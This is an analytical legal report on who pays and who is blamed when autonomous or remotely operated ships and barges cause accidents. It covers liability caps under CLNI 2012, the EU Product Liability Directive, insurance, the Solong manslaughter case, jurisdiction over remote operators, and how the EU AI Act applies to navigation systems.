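The other vessel's owner owed 7.8 million after the two debts were set off, but only has to pay 6.34 million because liability for property claims is capped at that amount. The ferry's owner therefore loses about 1.46 million. The loss would be greater if other people also had property claims, because all the claimants would share the 6.34 million. Claims for death and injury have a separate cap, which is twice as high.

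Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, so a ship without cabins, a galley or a bridge has a slightly lower liability cap than a conventional ship with the same cargo space. For a ship of this size, each reduction of 1,000 tons lowers the cap by 604,000 SDR, even though removing the crew does not reduce the damage the ship can do.

Inland vessels have their own treaty, CCNR's *Strasbourg Convention of 2012 on the Limitation of Liability in Inland Navigation* (2012), or CLNI 2012. It explicitly lets owners cap their liability for damage to locks. For a cargo vessel, the limit for death and injury is 400 SDR per tonne of deadweight (the weight it can carry) plus 1,400 SDR per kilowatt of engine power. The limit for all other claims is half of that, with a minimum of 200,000 SDR.

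A fairly typical large Rhine barge might carry 3,000 tonnes and have 1,000 kilowatts of engine power. Its cap for property claims is:

½ × [(3,000 × 400) + (1,000 × 1,400)] = 1,300,000 SDR

| Cap for one accident | 10,000-ton sea-going ship | Barge of 3,000 tonnes and 1,000 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Death and injury | 12.68 million SDR | 2.60 million SDR |
| Property and other claims | 6.34 million SDR | 1.30 million SDR |
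| The same property cap at €1.20 per SDR | €7.6 million | €1.6 million |

The accidents at Iffezheim and Müden each did about €5 million of damage. At the assumed exchange rate, the owner of the barge in this example would pay less than a third of that, and the public would pay the remaining €3.4 million. A smaller barge would have a lower liability cap.

The waterway authority might not get the whole €1.6 million either. Claimants normally share the money in proportion to their losses, and owners of vessels stuck behind a broken lock may have claims as well. In 1970 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed compensation for a vessel shut inside a blocked waterway, but not for vessels that the blockage kept out. Under CLNI 2012, a state can put claims for damage to locks and other waterway structures ahead of other property claims. Treaty Database's *Strasbourg Convention of 2012 on the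 Limitation of Liability in Inland Navigation* includes a declaration to this effect. In such a state, the claim for the lock could use up the entire fund before the owners of the trapped vessels receive anything.

Dangerous goods raise the cap to at least 10 million SDR, but only for damage resulting from their dangerous nature. If a remotely operated tanker hit a lock gate without leaking or catching fire, the ordinary cap would apply.

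### Who can use the cap, and who can lose it

CLNI 2012 limits the liability of a vessel's owner and operator, and of anyone whose mistakes they are responsible for. The 1996 protocol gives similar protection to managers and operators of sea-going ships. A remote operations firm will probably fall into one of these groups. If it does, a claimant gets no extra money by suing the firm as well as the owner, because they all share one cap.

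The owner loses the cap only if the claimant proves that the loss resulted from the owner's personal act or omission, and that the owner either intended the loss or acted recklessly, knowing that such a loss would probably result. IMO describes this system as "virtually unbreakable". In 2021 its Legal Committee agreed on a unified interpretation of the test, under which gross negligence isn't enough to remove the cap and the conduct of the master and crew is irrelevant (PortNews, *IMO Legal Committee agrees unified interpretation on limitation of liability*, 2021).

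The owner keeps the cap on liability if an employee steers while drunk. On a family barge, the owner is often the boatmaster, and an owner who steers while drunk could lose the cap because this is the owner's personal act. Having a separate company steer from shore may therefore make the owner less likely to lose the cap.

Automation could also have the opposite effect. Senior managers make more of the dangerous decisions on an automated ship than on a conventional one, where most fall to the crew. They choose the software, set the staffing of the remote centre and read the fault reports. If they kept using a navigation system after a dozen reports that it failed to recognise lock gates, a claimant would have a serious argument that they knew damage would probably result.

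This shift matters even more in the United States, which has not joined the convention. The US Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 ties the cap to the ship's value after the accident, but owners lose the cap if the cause was within their "privity or knowledge", which is much easier to prove than recklessness. The owner and manager of the *Dali* asked an American court to cap their liability at about $43.7 million, far below the cost of a new bridge. A poor decision about software at head office could defeat such a request.

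### The claim against the maker

A claimant who gets too little from the shipowner has a good reason to sue the maker of the navigation system. The maker isn't a shipowner, so it normally can't cap its liability as a shipowner can. But under ordinary negligence law, the claimant has to prove that the maker was careless, which is difficult when the evidence is the maker's own code and test results.

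The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes a manufacturer liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the damage, without any need to prove carelessness. Its definition of a product explicitly includes software. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (the original text had 9 December, which the EU corrected in May). Equipment already on ships and barges before then stays under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

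Only people can claim under the directive, not companies or public bodies. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not for property used exclusively for professional purposes. A passenger hurt in the ferry collision could claim, but the ferry company and a waterway authority with a broken lock could not. The directive also excludes lost income with no underlying injury or damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell AI agents, which will be liable for harm to people but not for money their customers lose.

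Families who live on their barges are an exception. If defective software steers another vessel into a barge that is both home and business, the damaged barge isn't used exclusively for professional purposes. Someone who owns it personally rather than through a company could arguably claim for the damage.

For those who can use it, the directive helps with proof in several ways:

- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible. If the maker fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
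- The court makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Breaking the voluntary MASS Code would not be enough, but breaking ES-TRIN, the technical standard for inland vessels, could be.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

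The maker can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though some countries restrict this defence.

Courts also have to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. This test is easy to apply to collision-avoidance software but harder to apply to a track guidance assistant, which can follow its line into a lock gate exactly as designed. An injured person would have to argue that the design was defective because it gave no warning of the lock. The manufacturer would owe that person just as much if the boatmaster had been asleep, because a third party's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability.

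Under the directive, a manufacturer that still controls its product's software is also liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply necessary safety updates. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then sells it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Most of Japan's automated ships are conversions of existing ones, and European barges can be converted too. A European yard that did such a conversion could become liable for the whole vessel, except for defects in parts it did not change. An owner who did the work could be liable in the same way. It is unclear whether that owner could still use the shipowner's cap on liability, because under the directive, national law cannot limit what an injured person receives.

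Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, including Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. France had not published one, and Luxembourg had made no known progress. According to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), Germany's new rules will cover software and AI from 9 December. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

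In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person can't simply enforce the directive against a private company. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the state may have to compensate people who suffer losses because of the delay.

Businesses and public authorities would have gained more from another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, because they too could have relied on it. The European Commission put it forward in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A waterway authority that wants to sue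 the maker of a track guidance assistant must therefore rely on national law.

### Who bears the loss in the end

An owner who has paid the victims can try to recover the money from the remote operations firm or the software supplier. Whether the owner succeeds depends mostly on its contracts with those companies, and those contracts don't bind the victims.

According to the law firm Haynes Boone's commentary *AUTOSHIPMAN 2024 and Certification for Autonomous Vessels in the U.K* (2025), the manager acts as the owner's agent under AUTOSHIPMAN, BIMCO's standard contract for ship managers. The owner, the manager or a third party can provide the remote operations centre. A manager who runs the centre must insure it, supply competent operators and follow the flag state's laws. The contract also records where the ship may operate, which depends on where the centre and its network can support it.

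The manager must use "best endeavours" and follow "sound ROC management practice" (an ROC is a remote operations centre). The contract doesn't define this practice, and the industry is too young to have settled customs. After an accident, an owner might argue that one operator should never have been in charge of three ships, but would have no accepted standard to cite. The parties should therefore set the important limits in the contract, such as the maximum number of ships per operator and the time allowed for taking control.

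AUTOSHIPMAN keeps the general division of liability from SHIPMAN, BIMCO's contract for managers of conventional ships. Under the 2009 edition of SHIPMAN, the manager is liable to the owner only for losses caused solely by negligence or deliberate wrongdoing by the manager or its staff, agents or subcontractors. That liability is normally capped at ten times the manager's annual fee. If the fee were €200,000, the owner could recover at most €2 million, compared with the €7.6 million it might have to pay after the ferry collision.

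Under the same edition, the manager isn't liable for the crew's negligence unless the manager failed in its own duty to provide a suitable crew. AUTOSHIPMAN counts remote operators as crew. If the clause applies to them unchanged, an owner could pay for a mistake made in the manager's own control room and have no claim against the manager, as long as the operator was properly qualified. This rule made sense when the crew were at sea under the master's command, but it makes less sense when they work on the manager's premises, so owners should negotiate a different one.

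Software licences often limit liability even further. Many suppliers exclude lost profits and cap their liability at the price of the licence, which could be a tiny fraction of the damage. The Product Liability Directive stops a manufacturer from using such terms against an injured person, but leaves the owner and supplier largely free to divide the cost between themselves.

### What insurers cover

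In practice, the owner's P&I club pays most large liability claims. The clubs in the International Group, which insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, generally do not exclude claims caused by computer failure or hacking. They do exclude war and terrorism from ordinary cover, and an attack on a ship's controls could count as either. Insurance for the ship itself is often narrower. A common clause excludes damage from malicious use of a computer but leaves accidental software faults covered.

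Insurance cover normally depends on the ship keeping its class and meeting the flag state's requirements. An owner who installs a major software update without the necessary survey could therefore lose the insurance as well as the certificate. If the owner's only asset was the damaged ship, a claimant might then recover little or nothing.

Some clubs already offer liability cover for small autonomous and remotely controlled vessels. One is the Shipowners' Club, which specialises in smaller vessels. Cover for large crewless cargo ships is harder to price because insurers have almost no past claims to learn from.

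Insurance also helps claimants only if the insurer pays. LISCR (2026), the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, reports that the IMO's Legal Committee discussed a sinking after which claimants could not effectively enforce the insurance. The committee found that some registries lack the capacity to check insurers properly. On inland waterways, CLNI 2012 caps an owner's liability but does not require the owner to carry any insurance to cover it.

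### Should owners pay without fault?

The cautious option is to keep the present system, in which the owner is liable for fault. The Legal Committee came close to this view in 2021, when it reviewed its treaties and concluded that they could accommodate autonomous ships without major changes, although some would need interpretation or amendment. Under this system, claimants know whom to sue, insurers know what they are covering, and a ferry's owner doesn't need to find out which supplier wrote the faulty code. However, victims bear their own losses when fault can't be proved.

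Others want strict liability, arguing that whoever profits from a new risk should pay for it, as shipowners already do for oil spills. One state raised this at IMO in May 2026 as a possibility for ships with more autonomy. In 2020, the European Parliament recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems generally, with caps of €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage, but the Commission did not propose it.

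Critics reply that an autonomous ship may prove safer than a crewed one, and that stricter liability would then penalise the safer ship. A ship can also switch between autonomous and manual operation several times in one voyage. If the liability rule switched too, the parties would argue about exactly when the software took over. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying strict liability to every ship with a MASS certificate, whatever mode it was in. In a collision between two such ships, a court would still have to compare their conduct to divide the loss.

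Another option is for the system's makers to share the liability. The Parliament's plan included companies that continuously define how a system works and supply it with data and support. Often only these companies can fix the software, so they should have a financial reason to do it. But a claimant might then face several defendants in different countries, each blaming the others, and a small software firm could go bankrupt before paying.

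Britain's law on self-driving cars avoids some of this trouble. The car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. Shipowners should likewise pay first, without proof of fault, for injuries to people outside the ship and for damage to locks, bridges and quays, and then recover the money from the maker if its software was at fault. The 1910 rules work well enough for claims between the owners of two ships that collide, since both can protect their own interests.

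None of these proposals would have much effect on compensation for a damaged lock unless the cap also changes. In the barge example, the waterway authority can recover at most €1.6 million of its €5 million loss, even if it proves fault. Strict liability would speed up payment but wouldn't raise that limit. Governments that want barge owners to pay for the locks they damage need to raise the limits in CLNI 2012, for conventional barges as well as automated ones.

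### The Legal Committee waits

IMO's Legal Committee, which would have to change the rules at sea, is moving slowly. In March 2025, it approved a report from a joint working group on autonomous ships and revised its road map, according to IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112), 24* (2025). In April 2026, it adopted another revised road map with minor changes.

However, LISCR reports that the committee rejected a proposal to set up a working group on the subject at its next session because it wanted the Maritime Safety Committee to make more progress on the MASS Code first. One participant also stressed that autonomous ships must not weaken the legal link between a ship and its flag state. This matters to claimants too, who face three legal systems when a ship is flagged in one country, steered from another and runs software from a third.

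The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code five weeks later, so the reason for waiting has largely gone. The Legal Committee could still reconsider when it meets in 2027. It should at least settle whether a remote operations firm counts as a ship's "operator" under the liability treaties, because the answer determines whether the firm can cap its liability and whether it must pay for a fuel spill even if it was not at fault. Until then, national courts will decide these questions case by case, and may well reach different answers.

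## Who is held personally responsible, and on what evidence?

The master is the person most likely to be prosecuted after a serious accident, and a remote operator is probably next. Insurance can pay for the damage, but people can still go to prison, lose a professional certificate or lose their job. A criminal court usually needs proof of serious fault, while the authority that issued the certificate can act on incompetence and an employer may need only a breach of company procedures. Someone acquitted in court can therefore still lose their certificate and their job.

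There is no known conviction over an accident with an autonomous cargo ship. The closest guide is a recent case about an ordinary autopilot.

### The master of the *Solong*

On 10 March 2025 the container ship *Solong*, on its way from Scotland to Rotterdam, hit the tanker *Stena Immaculate*, which was anchored off the east coast of England with more than 220,000 barrels of aviation fuel. Mark Pernia, a sailor on the *Solong*, died. In February 2026 a London jury convicted the ship's master, Vladimir Motin, of manslaughter by gross negligence. The judge sentenced Motin to six years in prison and told him that Pernia died "because of your gross negligence" (Baker, 2026, *R v Vladimir Motin*).

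The prosecutor said the *Solong* had been on course to hit the tanker for more than 30 minutes (DW). Motin said he knew the tanker was ahead but pressed the wrong button when he tried to take the ship out of autopilot (The Independent). His lawyer accepted that Motin was at fault but denied gross negligence (Insurance Journal, 2026).

In English law, a mistake that kills someone is manslaughter only if the prosecution proves that the defendant's breach of duty created a serious and obvious risk of death and was bad enough to be a crime.

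Motin had also left the bridge safety alarm switched off, contrary to SOLAS. He didn't sound the alarm, slow down or attempt a crash stop before the impact, according to Lloyd's List's *Solong master jailed for six years over fatal tanker crash*. A confusing autopilot might excuse pressing the wrong button, but it wouldn't explain these other failures. A remote operator who struggles with an override would likewise be asked what else they tried and whom they warned.

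### Who else could face charges?

General crimes such as manslaughter can apply to a remote operator, but some maritime offences may not. Britain's Merchant Shipping Act 1995 makes it a crime for a master or seaman to endanger a ship or a life through neglect. The Act defines a master as someone in command or charge of a ship, which could include someone ashore. But it defines a seaman as someone employed on board, which seems to leave out an ordinary remote operator. The American law on manslaughter by ship's officers has a similar gap, because it refers to people employed "on" a vessel. *Remote Control and Autonomous Shipping*, a study of UK law, concludes that new legislation is needed to deal with criminal law issues that might emerge.

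Company officers have been hard to convict. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter case against the ferry company collapsed because prosecutors could not show that any one senior person was guilty. Since 2008 British prosecutors have been able to charge a company with corporate manslaughter if the way its senior managers organised its work was a substantial part of a gross failure. This could cover a decision to give one operator too many ships. Convicting the managers themselves would still require an ordinary manslaughter charge. American law is more direct, and allows an executive in charge of a ship's operation to be punished for knowingly and wilfully allowing the neglect that killed someone.

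Software engineers are the least likely to be held personally responsible. They have no seafarer's certificate to lose, and maritime offences don't mention them. An engineer who hid test results showing that a system failed to detect small ferries could face a serious charge. More often, dozens of people will have written, tested and approved the software, and no one person's mistake will look grossly negligent.

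Remote operators may also face personal claims for compensation. The international treaty on oil spills from tankers directs claims to the shipowner and protects the crew, the pilot and others who perform services for the ship, but it doesn't explicitly mention remote operators. AlphaGalileo's *When an Autonomous Ship Spills Oil, Who Is Legally Protected?* summarises a study by the researcher Şar, who warns that courts in one country might protect an operator from a negligence claim while courts in another would not. IMO is considering whether to extend the protection to remote operators. It should, because an operator's savings would add almost nothing to the compensation for a large spill.

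Losing a certificate is a more likely penalty than prison. Many remote operators will hold a seafarer's certificate, and there is no separate international certificate for remote operation yet. To stop someone from working at a console, an authority might therefore have to bar them from working at sea as well.

### An operator, a ship and an accident in three countries

Suppose an Indian citizen works at a remote operations centre in Norway and steers a cargo ship flagged in Liberia. The ship hits a Danish ferry and kills a passenger.

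If the collision happens in Denmark's territorial sea, Denmark can prosecute. Article 27 of UNCLOS discourages coastal states from making arrests over crimes aboard passing foreign ships, except when the consequences extend to the coastal state. A death on a Danish ferry meets this condition. An English court could likewise try Motin, a Russian in command of a Portuguese-flagged ship, because prosecutors placed the collision in the Humber estuary.

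A different rule applies farther out to sea. It dates back to a 1926 collision between the French steamer *Lotus* and a Turkish ship that killed eight Turkish citizens. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, and the international court of the time allowed it. Shipping nations disliked the result because officers could face trial in any country whose ship they hit. In 1952 they agreed on a convention that largely reversed it. Some parties kept the right to prosecute offences in their own territorial waters, as Antigua and Barbuda did in a declaration reproduced by i-law.

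Under Article 97 of UNCLOS, only the flag state or the accused person's own country may bring criminal or disciplinary proceedings against the master or "any other person in the service of the ship" after a collision on the high seas or in an exclusive economic zone. Only the state that issued a person's professional certificate can withdraw it.

A remote operator is probably "in the service of the ship". If so, Norway, where the operator works, would have no right to prosecute. Only Liberia and India would, and their police can't arrest anyone in Norway.

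| State | Collision in Danish territorial sea | Collision on the high seas | Can its police arrest the operator at work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Can prosecute | Cannot prosecute | No |
| Liberia (flag state) | Can prosecute if its law allows | Can prosecute | No |
| India (operator's nationality) | Can prosecute if its law allows | Can prosecute | No |
| Norway (remote centre) | Can prosecute if its law allows | Probably cannot prosecute | Yes |

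Halog and Margat (2025) argue in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres* that the part of UNCLOS on flag states covers only the sea, so it doesn't apply to a building on land, and that remote operators are not "crew". They discuss a flag state's general duty to control its ships, but article 97 is in the same part of the convention, so their reading might free Norway to act. But Liberia would then lose its authority under UNCLOS over the people who steer its ships.

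Halog and Margat acknowledge that most writers count remote operators as crew. An international tribunal also held in 1999 that a ship and "every person involved or interested in its operations" form a unit linked to the flag state. Halog and Margat reply that the tribunal meant people and cargo physically on the ship. The majority view is more convincing, because a flag state can't effectively control a ship without authority over whoever is steering it.

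Their practical objection is stronger. Even if Liberia's law applies to the centre, Liberian officials can't search it or arrest anyone there without Norway's consent. Liberia would have to ask for extradition, which usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries.

Stępień and Rivera León (2025), in *Law Enforcement in Autonomous Shipping*, suggest new agreements that would treat staff ashore as if they were present in the coastal state's waters and require states to extradite suspects and help investigators. They also discuss giving jurisdiction to whichever state is best placed to enforce the law. That would be practical, but operators need to know in advance whose criminal law applies to them. A clearer rule would require the state where the control centre is located to either prosecute or extradite. Until such a rule exists, a flag administration could refuse to approve control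 centres in countries that have no arrangement for this kind of cooperation.

The prosecuting country can make a great difference to the accused. MarineLink contrasts Motin's trial with the case of Ali Albokhari, a captain serving 30 years in a Turkish prison. The circumstances differ, but David Hammond of Human Rights at Sea sees a mismatch in due process and access to justice.

### Blame without control

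Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The title compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, but a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, while the blamed operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full. Managers had also ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters. Early news reports nevertheless concentrated on human error.

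Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. They responded wrongly, and the plane crashed less than five minutes later. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

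Elish also describes a problem with how regulators certify autopilots. They consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, they recognise only human error, even when the handover was badly designed. The MASS Code could create the same problem, because once an administration accepts a figure for the "ample time" an operator needs, any system that meets it will appear faultless.

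Her argument is limited to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and she doesn't analyse legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Blame fell on the manufacturer's software, partly because months of inquiries had taken place before the public heard of the accidents.

Events since her article partly support her argument. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber in 2019. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking, but the driver could brake manually and had a duty to watch the road.

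The case for naming a responsible person is that otherwise a company can tell a victim's family that the system failed and nobody was to blame. The *Herald* prosecution showed how hard it can be to establish who is responsible within a large organisation. A master who might go to prison also has a strong reason to refuse an unsafe voyage, which puts pressure on the company to fix the problem. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way.

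Both arguments depend on what the master can do. The MASS Code provides for the master to receive alerts, approve the voyage plan and intervene, so it is fair to blame a master who ignores an alert, approves a dangerous route or knowingly lets the ship leave its operational envelope. But the company usually chooses the software, the data connection and the number of ships per operator. A master should answer for those choices only if they knew of the danger and had a real chance to refuse.

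By this test, Motin was not in a moral crumple zone. He had plenty of time and could have left the alarm on, called for help or stopped the ship. The situation is very different for an operator who has 20 seconds to rescue one of three ships.

The gross negligence requirement gives that operator some protection in an English criminal court. American prosecutors need to prove only ordinary negligence against a ship's officer, and an employer may need even less to dismiss someone. A wrongly blamed operator is therefore more likely to lose their job than go to prison, at least in England. Companies should keep a named master but also name the senior manager who approved the staffing and the software, so that investigators don't have to start with whoever was at the controls.

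### What the recordings can show

Recordings are often the deciding evidence on whether an operator had a real chance to act. Prosecutors in the *Solong* case used the voyage data recorder, CCTV, audio from the ship and a maritime expert, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over ‘exceptionally bad’ negligence* (2026). Even so, Baker had to rule separately after the verdict on what had happened on the bridge, to decide how culpable Motin was.

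The MASS Code calls for more data than a conventional ship keeps. Every MASS should have a voyage data recorder, which SOLAS generally requires only on cargo ships of at least 3,000 gross tonnage. The ship's systems should also log enough to "restore a complete record" of operations, including remote operation and automated decisions. The minimum storage time is 30 days, compared with four days for track guidance data on the Rhine. The remote operations centre should keep its data in tamper-proof storage.

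Suppose an automated ship hits a ferry. A good log might record that the software first classified the ferry as a buoy, then corrected itself and raised an alert at 21:04:40. It might also record that the operator pressed the override at 21:05:05 and that the rudder moved two seconds later. Investigators could then compare the operator's 25-second response time with the time the concept of operations allowed.

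Investigators still might not know why the software identified an object as a buoy. Software trained on examples calculates its answer from millions of numbers, and a log of the answer doesn't include a reason a person could read. Investigators can try to find one by rerunning the original camera pictures through the same software and changing one thing at a time, such as removing the glare from the water. They need the raw pictures and the exact version of the software to do this, but the code doesn't expressly require anyone to keep either.

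Saving storage space is a weak reason to delete the camera footage. Eight cameras recording at 5 megabits a second each would produce about 13 terabytes in 30 days, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives.

The Uber accident shows why investigators also need the developer's design documents. The car's data showed that the software had classified the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle. US investigators later found that the software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

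The IMO calls for software to be "transparent and explainable" in all its decision-making. Under the provision, this mainly means that the relevant staff should understand the technology and how its makers developed it. A supplier could meet that standard without being able to explain a particular mistake.

Investigators can also learn little from logs about what the operator noticed. On a conventional ship, microphones on the bridge record what the officers say to each other, but a crewless ship has no officers on the bridge to record. The code covers data the centre uses, produces, sends or receives, but doesn't clearly include conversations or the picture on the operator's screen. Administrations should require recordings of both, with clocks that match the ship's, so that investigators can tell whether the video reached the operator in time. Operators may reasonably object to constant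 recording, so companies should use these recordings only after an accident or near miss.

A thirty-day retention period is enough after a collision, when everyone knows to save the data. It may be too short when another crew reports a near miss weeks later, or when a software fault becomes apparent only after causing the same error on several ships.

### Safety investigators and courts

Safety investigators try to find out why an accident happened so that it doesn't happen again. Under IMO's rules for these investigations, they don't assign blame or decide who is liable, which is left to the courts. This separation encourages witnesses to be honest, because an operator who admits to being confused by a display might otherwise help to convict themselves. British courts generally can't use a marine safety report to decide who was to blame, but the original recordings have less protection,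 as the *Solong* trial shows.

UNCLOS requires the flag state to hold an inquiry after an accident on the high seas that kills or seriously injures another state's nationals, or seriously damages its ships or the marine environment (text in IMO's *Selected Bibliography Of UNCLOS Requirements And Recommendations Related To Marine Safety Investigation*). The flag state and the other state must cooperate. This provision doesn't mention the state hosting a remote operations centre, but IMO's investigation rules let a state with important information take part.

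Under the MASS Code, the flag administration and other marine investigation authorities should get the logged data on request. The Code doesn't list police, courts or injured people, so they have to rely on national law to get the data.

The EU revised its directive on marine accident investigations in 2024, and member states have until 27 June 2027 to put the changes into national law. The directive keeps safety investigations independent of criminal ones and gives investigators access to relevant information held by owners, classification societies and other parties established in their country. Those parties should include a software maker based there, but not one whose only office is in California or Seoul.

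Under the MASS Code, software should be auditable and traceable to the companies that develop, deploy or operate it, but no provision expressly obliges a maker to give investigators its code, training data or test results. The new EU rules on product liability let courts order disclosure, but only in claims by injured people. Flag administrations could solve much of the problem before a ship sails by approving a navigation system only if its maker agrees to keep a copy of every version used and help investigators run it again after an accident.

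## How do general AI rules apply to ships?

General AI rules apply to ships mostly indirectly. The European Union's AI Act leaves marine equipment to a separate directive and probably doesn't treat the navigation of inland vessels as high-risk. The MASS Code has its own principles for software, but few of them include a threshold for compliance, so a lot depends on the risk assessment for each ship.

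### How the AI Act sorts systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, whose makers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical records, design for human oversight, and test for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The Act covers only systems that infer from their inputs what output to produce, not software that just carries out rules written by people. It covers a camera system that has learned to recognise boats, but may not cover a basic track guidance assistant that uses a fixed formula to bring a barge back to its planned track.

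A system can count as high-risk because of the product it belongs to or what people use it for. Article 6(1) sets two conditions for the product route. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I. That product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, which usually means that an outside body checks it before sale. For the use route, Annex III lists sensitive uses such as border control and electricity supply.

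The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and clarified what a safety component is. A component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that steers a ship along the most economical route has no safety purpose but could still be a safety component because a malfunction could cause a collision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give lane assistance in cars as a similar example.

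The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products.

### Why marine equipment has its own route

The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys. The marine equipment directive is in Section B, as Springlex's *Annex I List of union harmonisation legislation* shows. For Section B, the Act adds little more than the high-risk classification, a provision on testing and amendments to other laws.

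One of those amendments, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 105*, adds a sentence to the marine equipment directive. Under that sentence, the Commission must "take into account" the requirements for high-risk systems when it works on standards for AI safety components.

The Commission has limited influence because, under the directive, it mainly promotes international standards at IMO and in standards bodies. It can write its own standards only in exceptional cases, for example if no international standard exists and there is a serious threat to safety. The AI Act's requirements will therefore affect a ship's radar mainly if Europeans persuade the rest of IMO or the standards bodies to adopt similar ones.

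The EU was stricter with industrial machinery. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to Section B too, but they oblige the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. For the other Section B laws, the EU expects such requirements only "in due course".

An autonomous navigation system may not count as marine equipment under EU law. The Marine Equipment Directive covers equipment on EU-flagged ships that needs the flag state's approval under a binding IMO instrument. Radars, electronic charts and ordinary autopilots need this approval, so AI that works as a safety component in one of them is high-risk under the AI Act, though the Act's high-risk duties apply only indirectly. The MASS Code is voluntary, so the directive doesn't apply to a system that only the Code covers. The most autonomous equipment on a ship could therefore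 fall outside the high-risk category while AI in the ship's radar falls within it. This may change once the Code becomes binding.

The AI Act treats pleasure boats more strictly than commercial ships. *Annex I* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the directive on recreational craft in Section A, and many larger seagoing yachts need an outside check before sale. From August 2028, the maker of an AI autopilot for such a yacht will probably have to meet all the high-risk requirements, while the maker of a system that steers a 10,000-ton container ship won't. This difference is hard to justify by the damage each vessel can do. Even for yachts, a manufacturer can keep selling a model already on the market before the deadline unless its design changes.

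The 2026 amendments let member states allow real-world tests of high-risk Section B systems, including those in marine equipment, to check them against the Act's requirements. A state must first adopt a framework with detailed rules and notify the Commission. The Act's regulatory sandboxes, however, are open to these systems only to the extent that the requirements have become part of the sector's own law.

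### Is navigation AI on inland vessels high-risk?

Orzechowski thinks AI for route planning, collision avoidance and similar tasks on autonomous inland vessels is likely to be high-risk. She argues that such systems perform safety functions and probably need third-party assessment, and that the vessels will operate in, or interact with, critical infrastructure. Neither argument fits the text of the Act well.

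Orzechowski's first argument conflicts with Annex I, which does not list the directive that makes the technical standard ES-TRIN binding for inland vessels. The European Commission describes the list as exhaustive, so it doesn't help her argument that the software performs a safety function or that an inspection body examines the barge. For the third-party assessment, she relies on the EU's market surveillance regulation, but that isn't in Annex I either.

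Another law in Annex I might apply to some of the equipment. A navigation system with a satellite receiver can count as radio equipment, which falls under a law in Section A. But makers of radio equipment can assess its safety themselves, and since July a product doesn't qualify if it needs an outside check only for reasons such as radio interference. A crane mounted on a barge could count as machinery, but the rules would then cover only the AI that controls the crane.

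The Act defines critical infrastructure broadly, by reference to a directive that also covers water transport. But the infrastructure entry in Annex III, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers only safety components that help to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The argument about infrastructure is mistaken because it relies on the broad definition rather than this list, which doesn't include waterway traffic.

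The term "digital infrastructure" doesn't cover a vessel's navigation software. DATUREX's *Recital 55* ties the term to a list in the same directive, which includes services such as data centres and public communications networks. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A remotely operated barge uses a mobile network, but its navigation software doesn't help to run that network. The law firm McCann FitzGerald also reads the draft guidelines restrictively, calling the category a "narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

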